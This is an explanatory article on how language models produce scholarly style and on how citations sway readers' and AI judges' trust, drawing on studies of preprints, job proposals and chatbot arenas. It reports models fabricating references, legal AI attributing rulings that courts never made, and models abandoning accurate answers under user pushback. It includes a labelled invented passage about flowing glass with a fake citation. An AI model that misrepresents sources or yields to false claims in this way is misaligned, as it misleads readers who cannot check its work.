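# Scholarly style and factual reliability in AI-generated text

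## What scholarly style is and how language models produce it

Scholarly style is the way researchers write in papers, reviews and academic books. Its most visible features are references to earlier work, technical vocabulary, an impersonal tone and qualifications such as "may" or "suggests". Students usually take years to learn it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce it within seconds on almost any subject, and can use it for false statements as well as true ones. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science study how readers judge such text and how often its content is as good as its style.

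The following passage is an invention. Its central claim is false, and its reference leads to no real paper.

> Silicate glass retains appreciable fluidity at ambient temperature. Harwell and Lindqvist (2011) demonstrated that viscous deformation under gravity accounts for the thickening of medieval window panes at the lower edge. Differences in potash content may explain some of the regional variation in the rate of flow.

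Glass at room temperature does not flow enough to thicken a window, even over many centuries. Old panes are uneven because medieval glassmakers could not make flat sheets of even thickness. "Viscous deformation" and "potash content" are real technical terms. "Demonstrated" is a booster, a word that strengthens a claim, and "may" is a hedge, a word that weakens one. The hedge is oddly placed, because it qualifies a side remark about potash while the false claim about flowing glass is left unqualified. A reader in a hurry would probably still think the author was careful.

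### Fluency, register, reliability and verifiability

The glass passage is easy to read, sounds like research and is wrong. Keeping such judgments apart takes four terms.

*Fluency* means that the sentences are grammatical and easy to follow on a first reading. In linguistics, a *register* is the variety of language that goes with a situation. People use different words and sentence forms in a laboratory report than in a phone call, for example. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tracing such differences to purpose, audience, medium and the conditions under which people speak or write. The scholarly register is the one typical of research writing.

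A writer or program is *reliable* to the degree that its statements are true. A text is *verifiable* if it gives readers a practical way to check its statements, such as a source to look up or a measurement to repeat.

Each sentence below has the property beside it and lacks the other three.

| Invented sentence | Its one property |
|---|---|
| Glass is just a very slow liquid, and that is why old windows sag. | Fluency |
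| Fenestral basal thickening instantiates the gravitational rheology of vitreous silicates. | Scholarly register |
| Old window fat at bottom, is glassmaker did it, no drip. | Reliability |
| Glass more soft than candle wax, both scratch with fingernail, then see. | Verifiability |

Readers confuse these properties because real text mixes them. The reference to Harwell and Lindqvist makes the glass passage look verifiable, but a reader who searches for the paper finds nothing. Nieth and colleagues, who measure how closely model text matches human writing in a given register, warn that even the closest match guarantees neither fluency nor factual correctness.

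### What references, technical terms and hedges are for

In human scholarship, a reference lets a reader find the cited work, see what was done, and decide whether it supports the claim. This only works if the cited work exists and does support the claim. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026), a framework for revising papers without changing their claims, also distinguishes evidence from citation. An extra reference adds nothing when a claim rests on an author's own data, on official records or on reasoning that the paper sets out in full. Rudkin's test for any sentence is the question "what exact evidence licences this wording?"

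Researchers use technical terms for precision. "Viscosity", unlike "runniness", has a definition and a unit of measurement. Researchers repeat a technical term where a novelist might vary it, because a synonym could suggest a second quantity. Rudkin therefore ranks a fixed technical distinction above stylistic variety.

The standard studies of hedges and boosters come from the applied linguist Ken Hyland. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, analysed 56 papers from eight disciplines and interviewed academics about their choices. A larger study followed: Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, searched 240 papers, about 1.4 million words, again from eight disciplines. He defines a hedge as a device that withholds complete commitment to a claim, implying that the claim rests on plausible reasoning and not on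 certain knowledge. A booster, such as "definitely" or "prove", expresses certainty. Hedges appeared 14.5 times per thousand words and boosters 5.8 times. (For scale, Hyland cites a standard grammar of English that puts passive constructions at 18.5 per thousand.)

A hedge can be part of a claim. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug may lower blood pressure in older patients" are different claims that need different evidence. An editor who deletes "may" to tighten the prose changes the paper's claim.

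Hedging has never been a reliable measure of certainty, even in human writing. Hyland found 20.0 hedges per thousand words in marketing papers and 18.5 in philosophy, against 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in mechanical engineering. Part of his explanation is that researchers in the humanities and social sciences control fewer variables and share fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they write more cautiously. Yet philosophers also used the most boosters, words that express certainty, at 9.7 per thousand words. A sociologist who wanted to stand behind claims even when uncertain of them told Hyland, "I'm building a façade of authority when I write". A biologist advised caution because bold claims may not get published.

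The guide to research writing from RMIT, an Australian university, gives two motives for hedging. Hedges show that a writer knows what sort of claim the research supports, and they guard against criticism. Hyland counted words and interviewed the writers who used them, but did not check whether hedged claims turned out to be wrong more often than boosted ones, so this method cannot show how much of hedging comes from each motive. Language models learned to write from text in which the two motives were already mixed.

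### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece from all the text so far, selects one, usually from among the more likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes this as generating *w*₄ from the words *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. For instance, "most" is a strong candidate after "one of the". The same paper counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in its collection of human text.

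None of these steps separately checks whether the sentence is true. Models write true sentences to the extent that true continuations are also probable, which they often are on well-documented subjects. Recent models also generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them catch many of their own errors, but they generate that reasoning by the same procedure.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of existing text. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar and many facts. It also learns style, such as following two surnames with a year in brackets, so it can produce a fabricated reference (one to a work that does not exist).

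A *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They then use *preference training*, in which human or machine judges compare answers and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers now often add training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

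The stages after pretraining seem to affect style considerably. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) split thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, into consecutive chunks of about 500 words. They gave six models the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's next chunk. For Meta's Llama 3, they could test both base and tuned versions. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The tuned models used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development" from "develop") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and kept to a dense, noun-heavy style even when the sample was informal speech.

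The models' style only partly matched that of a research paper. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in the same test, used the passive without a named agent only about half as often as people did. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which part of the later training was responsible for the models' style, because the companies do not publish the details.

Those models were from 2024. Nieth and colleagues tested seven open models, most of them newer, in five registers, including the introductions of computational linguistics papers. They counted 67 features in every text and used them to compute a distance between the human and model collections. This distance is the sum of the average similarities within each collection minus twice the average similarity between the two, so it is zero only when the collections match. Two samples of 600 human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model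 differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, and adding human examples to the prompt reduced the distance only a little. The models used longer words than people did in all five registers, and more nominalizations almost everywhere.

Language models write formally even when no one asks them to. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the same models across settings such as a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post, and found that they still wrote formally, and hedged most often, when the prompt gave no particular setting. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in editing, where three models that revised human essays used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The shift was nearly as large when the models were told to make minimal edits. People who revised the essays typically changed the frequency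 of any one class of word by less than 5%. A request for light editing gives a model no new evidence about the essay's subject, so the extra formality reflects the models' habits and doesn't indicate whether the essay is right.

It also matters whether the model can search the web. Without search, a model relies only on the internal numbers set during training. When it can search, it sends a query to a search engine and receives the text of some web pages, which is added to the text it is continuing. It can then copy an author's name or a figure from a page instead of reconstructing it, and the reader gets a link to follow. Search also improves accuracy. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays figures from OpenAI in which that model's hallucination rate, the rate at which it presents false statements as fact, averaged 10.9% and fell when web browsing was switched on.

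A language model that uses search can still cite a real source for something the source does not say. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes legal AI systems that retrieve real court cases and then attribute rulings to them that the courts never made. A reader who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

### How reliable the models are now

The strongest models of late 2026 are right most of the time on many tasks, including some very hard ones. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model's hallucination rate in OpenAI's testing was 4.2%, down from 12.2%.

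Because models are improving this quickly, published error rates soon become outdated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. A failure rate in a new paper therefore often describes a model more than a year old, and more often than not it overstates how badly current models do.

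Reliability is still uneven. Queen and Zou list errors in niche subjects among the failings that have weakened without disappearing. In research with backing from UNESCO and University College London, which appeared in IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), accuracy fell to 33.8% on the analysis of climate policy, and every model gave up accurate answers once users pushed back. (Queen and Zou count giving way to a challenge among the expired findings, so the result may depend on which models the researchers test and how hard the users push.)

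It is no longer disputed that language models can give correct answers. But a model can use the same formal prose to answer a mathematics problem that it would almost never get wrong and a policy question that it often would. The open question is where models write in a scholarly style without being reliable.

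## When writing style is evidence of reliability

Language models write formally whether or not they are right. This would do little harm if readers ignored style when they decide what to believe, but readers have had some reason to pay attention to it. The worry about scholarly style in AI-generated text rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Readers use style as evidence that a text is reliable.
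2. Style was fair evidence while good scholarly prose was hard to write without knowledge.
3. Language models produce the style at a cost that has nothing to do with knowledge.
4. The style therefore loses its value as evidence, and readers who still rely on it are misled.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses papers written by AI agents, argues that polished writing used to suggest that a researcher had spent time thinking, but that it no longer does once every manuscript looks professional.

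Experiments that add or remove one cue, such as a reference, can test whether readers use style to judge reliability at all. The other steps depend on what originally made style informative and on what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Costly signals and readers who cannot check

In economics, a signal is an action that lets others infer a quality they cannot see. Michael Spence gave the classic account in 1973, using education as an example. Suppose employers cannot observe ability, and able students find a degree easier to finish than others do. A degree can then indicate ability even if the courses teach nothing useful, because only able students find it worth the effort.

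A signal is evidence of a quality only if it is harder to produce without that quality. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to earn, employers could infer nothing about ability from it. Scholarly prose used to be harder for non-specialists to write. A specialist in medieval glass can write a paragraph about potash content in an hour, while an outsider would have to read for weeks first and would learn something about glass in the process. With a language model, either can produce the paragraph in seconds.

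It is reasonable to rely on cues when checking is impractical. Psychologists who study persuasion often distinguish between people who have enough time, interest and background knowledge to weigh a message's arguments and people who lack these and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or manner. Most readers do some of both, and even scientists rely on cues for most subjects outside their own field.

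Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this choice. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. Let *p* be the probability that the paper is correct, *V* the value of using a correct result, *D* the damage from using a wrong one, and *c* the effort of checking. The expected value is 0 for ignoring the paper, *pV* − *c* for checking it, and *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* for trusting it. When checking takes too much effort, the reader should trust the paper if *p* is above *D*/(*V* + *D*). If an error does twice as much damage as a correct result does good, that threshold is two-thirds. Kuhle takes *p* from the author's reputation, but the same arithmetic applies if a reader estimates it from style.

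### A worked example

Suppose that 60 of every 100 papers on a subject are sound, and that 70% of the sound papers and 35% of the unsound ones have a polished scholarly style. Then 42 sound papers and 14 unsound ones are polished, so a polished paper has a 42 in 56 chance of being sound, or 75%. A reader who sees that a paper is polished is therefore justified in raising their confidence that it is sound from 60% to 75%.

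Now suppose language models raise both rates to 90%. Then 54 sound and 36 unsound papers are polished, so a polished paper has a 60% chance of being sound, the same as any paper. A reader who still assumes 75% is 15 points too confident. If people who write unsound papers use models more than others do, the rates might instead become 85% for sound papers and 95% for unsound ones. A polished paper would then have about a 57% chance of being sound, slightly below the 60% for all papers.

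| Rates of polish (sound, unsound) | Polished papers per 100 (sound, unsound) | Chance a polished paper is sound | Chance an unpolished paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 35% | 42, 14 | 75% | 41% |
| 90%, 90% | 54, 36 | 60% | 60% |
| 85%, 95% | 51, 38 | 57% | 82% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Before anyone looks at style, the odds that a paper is sound are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 70/35, which is 2, and odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. When the rates are equal the ratio is 1 and the odds do not move, however good the prose is. (In the last row, rough prose has become a good sign. This probably wouldn't last, since anyone can ask a model to write roughly.)

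If readers who can't check a paper need at least a two-thirds chance that it is sound, they were right to trust polished papers when 75% were sound, but not now that the share has fallen to 60%. A reader who trusts every polished paper now accepts 36 unsound papers for every hundred papers overall, up from 14.

The example's result depends on the assumption that the share of sound papers stays at 60%. Suppose models also improved the content, so that 80% of texts were sound. If polish were equally common in sound and unsound texts, it would still not help readers tell them apart, but a reader who gave a polished text a 75% chance of being sound would now be slightly too cautious. So readers can lose a cue without becoming overconfident. The risk of overconfidence is greatest on subjects where models are still often wrong.

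### A test on job applications

Testing the argument against real data requires a record of who turned out to be good. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, which has such a record. Workers there apply for small coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it.

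Before language models spread, tailored proposals on a site where workers bid for jobs reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers valued tailoring, and a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job, and employers gave it much less weight. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

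Employers in this market adapted quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than 5 million cover letters from the same site. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived in April 2023. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. This weakens the claim that readers continue to be misled, at least where they get feedback. An employer who hires someone to build a website soon finds out whether it works, but someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a drug trial may never find out that it was wrong.

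Readers who adapt still lose information. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers know that proposals are worthless and ignore them. These employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

### Two million preprints

For research writing, the main evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The study covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

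To work out which authors had used a language model, they built on a method from Liang, Zhang and colleagues' *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025). They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. From the two versions they estimated how likely each word was to appear in a human sentence and in a rewritten one. The method treats the sentences of a new abstract as draws from the mixture (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*, where *P* describes human sentences and *Q* rewritten ones. It estimates the share of model-written sentences by finding the α that makes the abstract's sentences most probable. The researchers classed a preprint as assisted if its authors posted it after December 2022 and α was above 0.1.

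To measure output, they followed researchers with at least four papers from 2018 to 2021 and counted them as adopters from their first assisted preprint. Compared with researchers who had no assisted preprints, adopters then posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, for people with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, for people with Asian names at Asian institutions.

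For style, they reversed the sign of the Flesch reading ease score, a standard readability formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Adding five words per sentence raises the score by about 5 points, while adding one syllable to every fifth word raises it by about 17. The score therefore depends mostly on word length. The researchers measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024.

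Assisted preprints were more complex in all three collections. More complex preprints were more likely to reach publication if they were unassisted, but less likely if they were assisted. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word and promotional vocabulary, though it was much weaker for sentence length. The reversal also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's leaders, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that reviewers now have to deal with weaker "articles that look really good on the outside".

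The reversal is small after controlling for field and month of posting. For an arXiv preprint with an even chance of publication, the simplest estimates in the supplement imply that 25 more points of complexity raise that chance by about 2.5 percentage points if the preprint is unassisted and lower it by about 5.6 if it is assisted. With the controls, both changes shrink to roughly one point. Month matters because recent preprints have had less time to reach a journal. Complexity was therefore weak evidence of quality even in unassisted papers, far weaker than polish in the worked example, so the reversal could do little harm to a reader who relied on it. However, complexity is only one part of scholarly style, and the study did not measure the rest.

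### Publication, detection and selection

Publication is an imperfect measure of research quality here because the prose may also influence reviewers' decisions. Complex writing may once have accompanied better research, or reviewers may simply have preferred it. A preference alone would not show that style was a reliable guide to quality. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews and compared reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, one extra point for presentation was associated with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, after controlling for soundness and contribution scores. They caution that a reviewer's general impression could affect all the scores, and that clear presentation also helps readers assess the evidence.

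If complex AI-assisted papers did worse in peer review, their complexity probably did not mislead reviewers. The study is therefore better evidence that complex writing no longer indicates quality than that it misleads expert readers. The study did not test other readers.

Editors seem to have coped too. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. After ChatGPT's release, editors rejected 69.6% of papers whose abstracts had the most AI-written text without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those with little or no AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably didn't recognise the writing as AI-generated. The study also found that editors slightly favoured readable abstracts. It treats a low Flesch readability score as a sign of bad writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues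 treat it as a traditional sign of merit. Preferences may differ between fields, but long words are a poor measure of good scholarly prose.

The detection method certainly makes mistakes. It analyzes only abstracts, its vocabulary comes from one old model, and it misses text that authors have edited heavily. Its estimates correlate at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. If the errors were random, they would mix the two groups and make them look more alike, which would tend to hide a reversal.

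The evidence on output is weaker. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the measured date of adoption depends on output. If the detector has a 10% chance of flagging any given paper, someone who posts three papers in a month has a 27% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% for someone who posts one. Busy months are therefore more likely to be recorded as adoption months, so output can appear to rise around adoption even if adoption had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues left the month of adoption out of their overall estimate, but a busy period can last longer than a month. This problem does not affect the link between complexity and publication, which does not use adoption dates. *Organization Science* also received 42% more submissions after ChatGPT's release, a count that does not depend on a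 detector.

People may also be more likely to use models on weaker papers. In a longer version of their paper, Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not establish cause and effect. Gartenberg and colleagues found that the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant when they compared papers by the same author. This suggests that much of the difference in editors' decisions comes from differences between the people who use models heavily and those who don't.

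The cause hardly matters to a reader who wants to know how often polished papers are sound. The last row of the table applies whether using a model makes papers weaker or people writing weak papers are more likely to use one. The cause does matter to an author deciding whether to use a model and to a journal considering a ban.

### Non-native writers and author status

Many researchers will be glad to see the old signal go. In the worked example, 18 of the 60 sound papers lacked polish at the start, and a reader who judged by style gave each of them only a 41% chance of being sound. In real life, some of these papers would be good research written in the author's second language. Once 90% of papers are polished, only 6 sound papers lack polish. In the *Science* study, output also increased most among researchers who were likely to be writing in a second language. This is a real gain, and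 it is compatible with the argument, since style can be informative on average and still be unfair to many of the people judged by it.

Whether the gain extends to acceptance is less clear. At *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers at first screening at a rate about 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language than for other teams. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that AI use narrowed this gap.

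Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the author's pedigree and institution, which would disadvantage the newcomers whom language models have helped. Cui and colleagues report a similar shift on Freelancer.com, where the correlation between a worker's reputation score and contact from employers rose by 22% as cover letters lost their influence.

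Kuhle's model predicts the same for research. When papers take less effort to write, more are written, but readers have no more attention to give them, so they check a smaller share. In the extreme case, they trust every author above a certain reputation and ignore everyone else. Authors' names already influenced reviewers before ChatGPT. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, referees judged a paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a junior researcher. When they saw only the junior researcher's name, 65% recommended rejection. The share was 48% among referees who saw no name and 23% among those who saw only the laureate's.

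The opposite can also happen in the model. If AI reduces the effort of checking a paper faster than the effort of writing one, readers can check more authors, including unknown ones they would have ignored and famous ones they would have trusted.

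## Citations: how readers respond to them

Citations are the part of scholarly style that readers can check, but most people who read a chatbot's answer don't follow them. If they did so before believing the citations, a language model's bad citations would do little to persuade them. It therefore matters how seeing a citation affects readers who don't follow it.

### Existence, relevance and support

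A citation can fail because the work does not exist, is about something else, or is on the right topic but does not support the claim. The table checks for these problems in four invented references for the false claim that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows.

| Reference given for the claim | Does it exist? | Is it on the topic? | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
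| Harwell and Lindqvist (2011), a paper nobody wrote | No | No | No |
| A paper on dating medieval roof timbers | Yes | No | No |
| A paper on the potash content of medieval window glass | Yes | Yes | No |
| A travel guide that repeats the story about flowing glass | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The travel guide passes every test, but the claim is still false. Citation support means only that the cited work says what the sentence attributes to it, so a citation can support a claim even when the work is wrong.

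The tests take very different amounts of effort. A single search usually shows whether a paper exists, and its title or abstract shows what it is about. To check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, a reader has to get the full text, find the passage and understand it well enough to compare the two. The potash paper would therefore fool many people who would catch the other two bad references.

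Chatbots could make citations easier to check by showing the passage they rely on, but many do not. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and concluded that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

### Adding citations to the same answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers when the answer itself stays the same. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. The site cut ChatGPT's answers to at most three sentences and attached zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it.

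Some participants got web addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' searches, so a question about the moon might come with a link about mortgages. Participants then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

The site added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not have made it more accurate. Average trust still rose, from 7.73 without citations to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from one citation was small, about 0.16 of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

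Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the true effect could easily be zero. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations. Given the group sizes, the standard error on that gain should be around 0.1. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is.

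The design gives a better reason to think that random citations work. Until someone moved the mouse, a random citation and a relevant one looked exactly the same. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, they had no way to tell good citations from bad, so any trust that the bracketed number added should have been the same for both. (This makes the 0.27-point difference between relevant and random citations hard to explain, and part of it may be chance.)

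Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The result is a correlation, probably both because doubtful people check more and because people lose trust when they see a bad link. When participants looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their ratings of the next few answers did not fall measurably. Even these participants mostly tested relevance, because people can tell little from a web address about whether the page supports a claim.

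A larger experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), had similar results. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting data, and used a sample representative of the US population. Reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting text to show how confident the system was made people less willing to trust or share the results, even when the highlighting indicated high confidence. A company that wanted only to be trusted would therefore do better to add links of any quality than to tell users how confident its system is.

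Neither result shows how often people end up believing something false. The trust a citation adds is harmful only when it leads a reader to accept a wrong answer, which is called *overreliance*. Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Researchers can also show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. Thousands of such votes can reveal whether people tend to choose the answer with more citations, but only after allowing for the fact that some systems write better answers than others. The usual tool for this is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength *s*, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

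P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If the strengths are equal, each side wins half the time. If A is stronger by 1, it wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, much as chess ratings come from game results.

To study a feature such as the number of citations, researchers add a term γ*z* to the difference in strength between the two systems, *s*_A − *s*_B. Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, measured roughly in standard deviations, and γ is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If the systems are equally strong, γ is 0.209 and A's answer has one standard deviation more citations, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%. With two standard deviations more, it wins about 60% of the time.

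The strengths account for differences between systems, but not for differences between answers from the same system. If the best system also cites the most, its wins raise its *s* rather than γ. But a chatbot may cite more when it finds more useful material, and γ will then include some of the readers' liking for that material.

### What the public prefers

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public website preferred chatbot answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209) and had a stronger preference for longer answers (0.334). Visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for one. In seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations from 11,650 people in 136 countries, with 12,652 votes.

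Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, the model split the answers into single claims, read the web page cited for each, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so the answer with more citations of either kind had about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

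Taken at face value, these figures mean that an irrelevant citation raised readers' preference for an answer as much as a supporting one did. There are reasons to discount them a little. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for length. A language model labeled the citations, and whenever it confused the two categories, it made their effects look more alike. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the data are correlational.

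The irrelevant citations also often came close to supporting the claim. Some of the pages were loosely related to it, and some claims went slightly beyond what the page said, so a visitor would usually have had to read the page to notice. Visitors may have paid more attention to where a citation led, since they slightly favoured answers that cited technical forums, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for questions about the news.

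### What researchers prefer

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) used the same method with 102 graduate students as voters. They worked in fields from crop science to linguistics, and each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. Both chatbots worked from the same 30 retrieved passages, and the site removed bold text and bullet points so that formatting would not sway the voters. For the analysis of support, OpenAI's o4-mini labelled the citations behind 3,000 votes.

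| Feature of the answer | Public: Miroyan and colleagues | Researchers: Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

Each percentage is the chance that an answer wins when it has one more unit of the feature than its rival and the two systems are equally strong. Among researchers, the number of citations hardly mattered, and citations that failed to support the text made an answer less likely to win. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. Contradicting citations alone could explain the negative figure, although the public did not mark answers down even for those.

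Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separating the number of citations from their variety. They used the 12,249 comparisons that had a clear winner and measured variety by entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Entropy is higher when an answer spreads its citations over more sources. An answer that cites one paper four times has an entropy of 0. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers twice each.

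Hou and colleagues found that citing a wider variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning researchers' votes by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation, while adding more citations lowered it by 3.5. Both effects are small, and the one for variety is only just statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive effect of the number of citations in votes from the same site, probably because answers with more citations usually draw on more sources too. Hou and colleagues held variety, length and content constant, so the additional citations they measured mostly repeated the same sources.

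The same preferences appeared in a second dataset, ResearchQA, in which 31 PhD-level annotators had compared answers from two models. The estimates, 11.7 points in favour of variety and 6.5 against quantity, are rough because Hou and colleagues could use only 169 of these comparisons. These annotators also penalised mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list, which anyone can see without opening a source. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches did about 10 points worse.

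Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations support the claims they accompany, so the evidence that researchers reward such support comes from the 3,000 votes that o4-mini labelled. A second study of this would be useful. The evidence that researchers aren't impressed by a large number of citations is stronger.

### Language models as judges

In preference training, the judge is often another language model, which is cheaper than a panel of graduate students. Hou and colleagues had four openly available models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, judge the same pairs of answers. They presented every pair in both orders because some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first.

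On the SciArena pairs, a one-standard-deviation increase in citation variety raised preference for an answer by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the four judges, compared with 1.8 points among people. The judges differed in how they responded to the number of citations. More citations lowered preference by 12.8 points for Skywork, the only judge its developers had trained specifically for judging, and by 2.1 points for Llama, while the other two showed no clear preference. All but Skywork strongly favoured longer answers, which the researchers did not. On ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues found no sign that the judges penalised mismatched references as strongly as people had.

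Hou and colleagues also damaged the references, but not the text, of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. In separate runs, they changed the publication years to future ones, changed them to wrong past ones, scrambled the words in the titles, and swapped the web addresses so that each title linked to another paper's page. The judges' preference for the damaged answer fell by 6 to 20 points with wrong years or scrambled titles, but by only 2 to 4 points with swapped addresses, a drop that was statistically significant for just two of the judges.

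Swapped addresses are probably the worst of these faults for someone who wants to check a claim, since every link opens the wrong paper. The judges could not open links, so they reacted to what looked wrong on the page. They did so inconsistently, penalizing wrong past years more than impossible future ones. These judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger judge with web search could follow each link and read the page. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents.

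### Expertise, access and stakes

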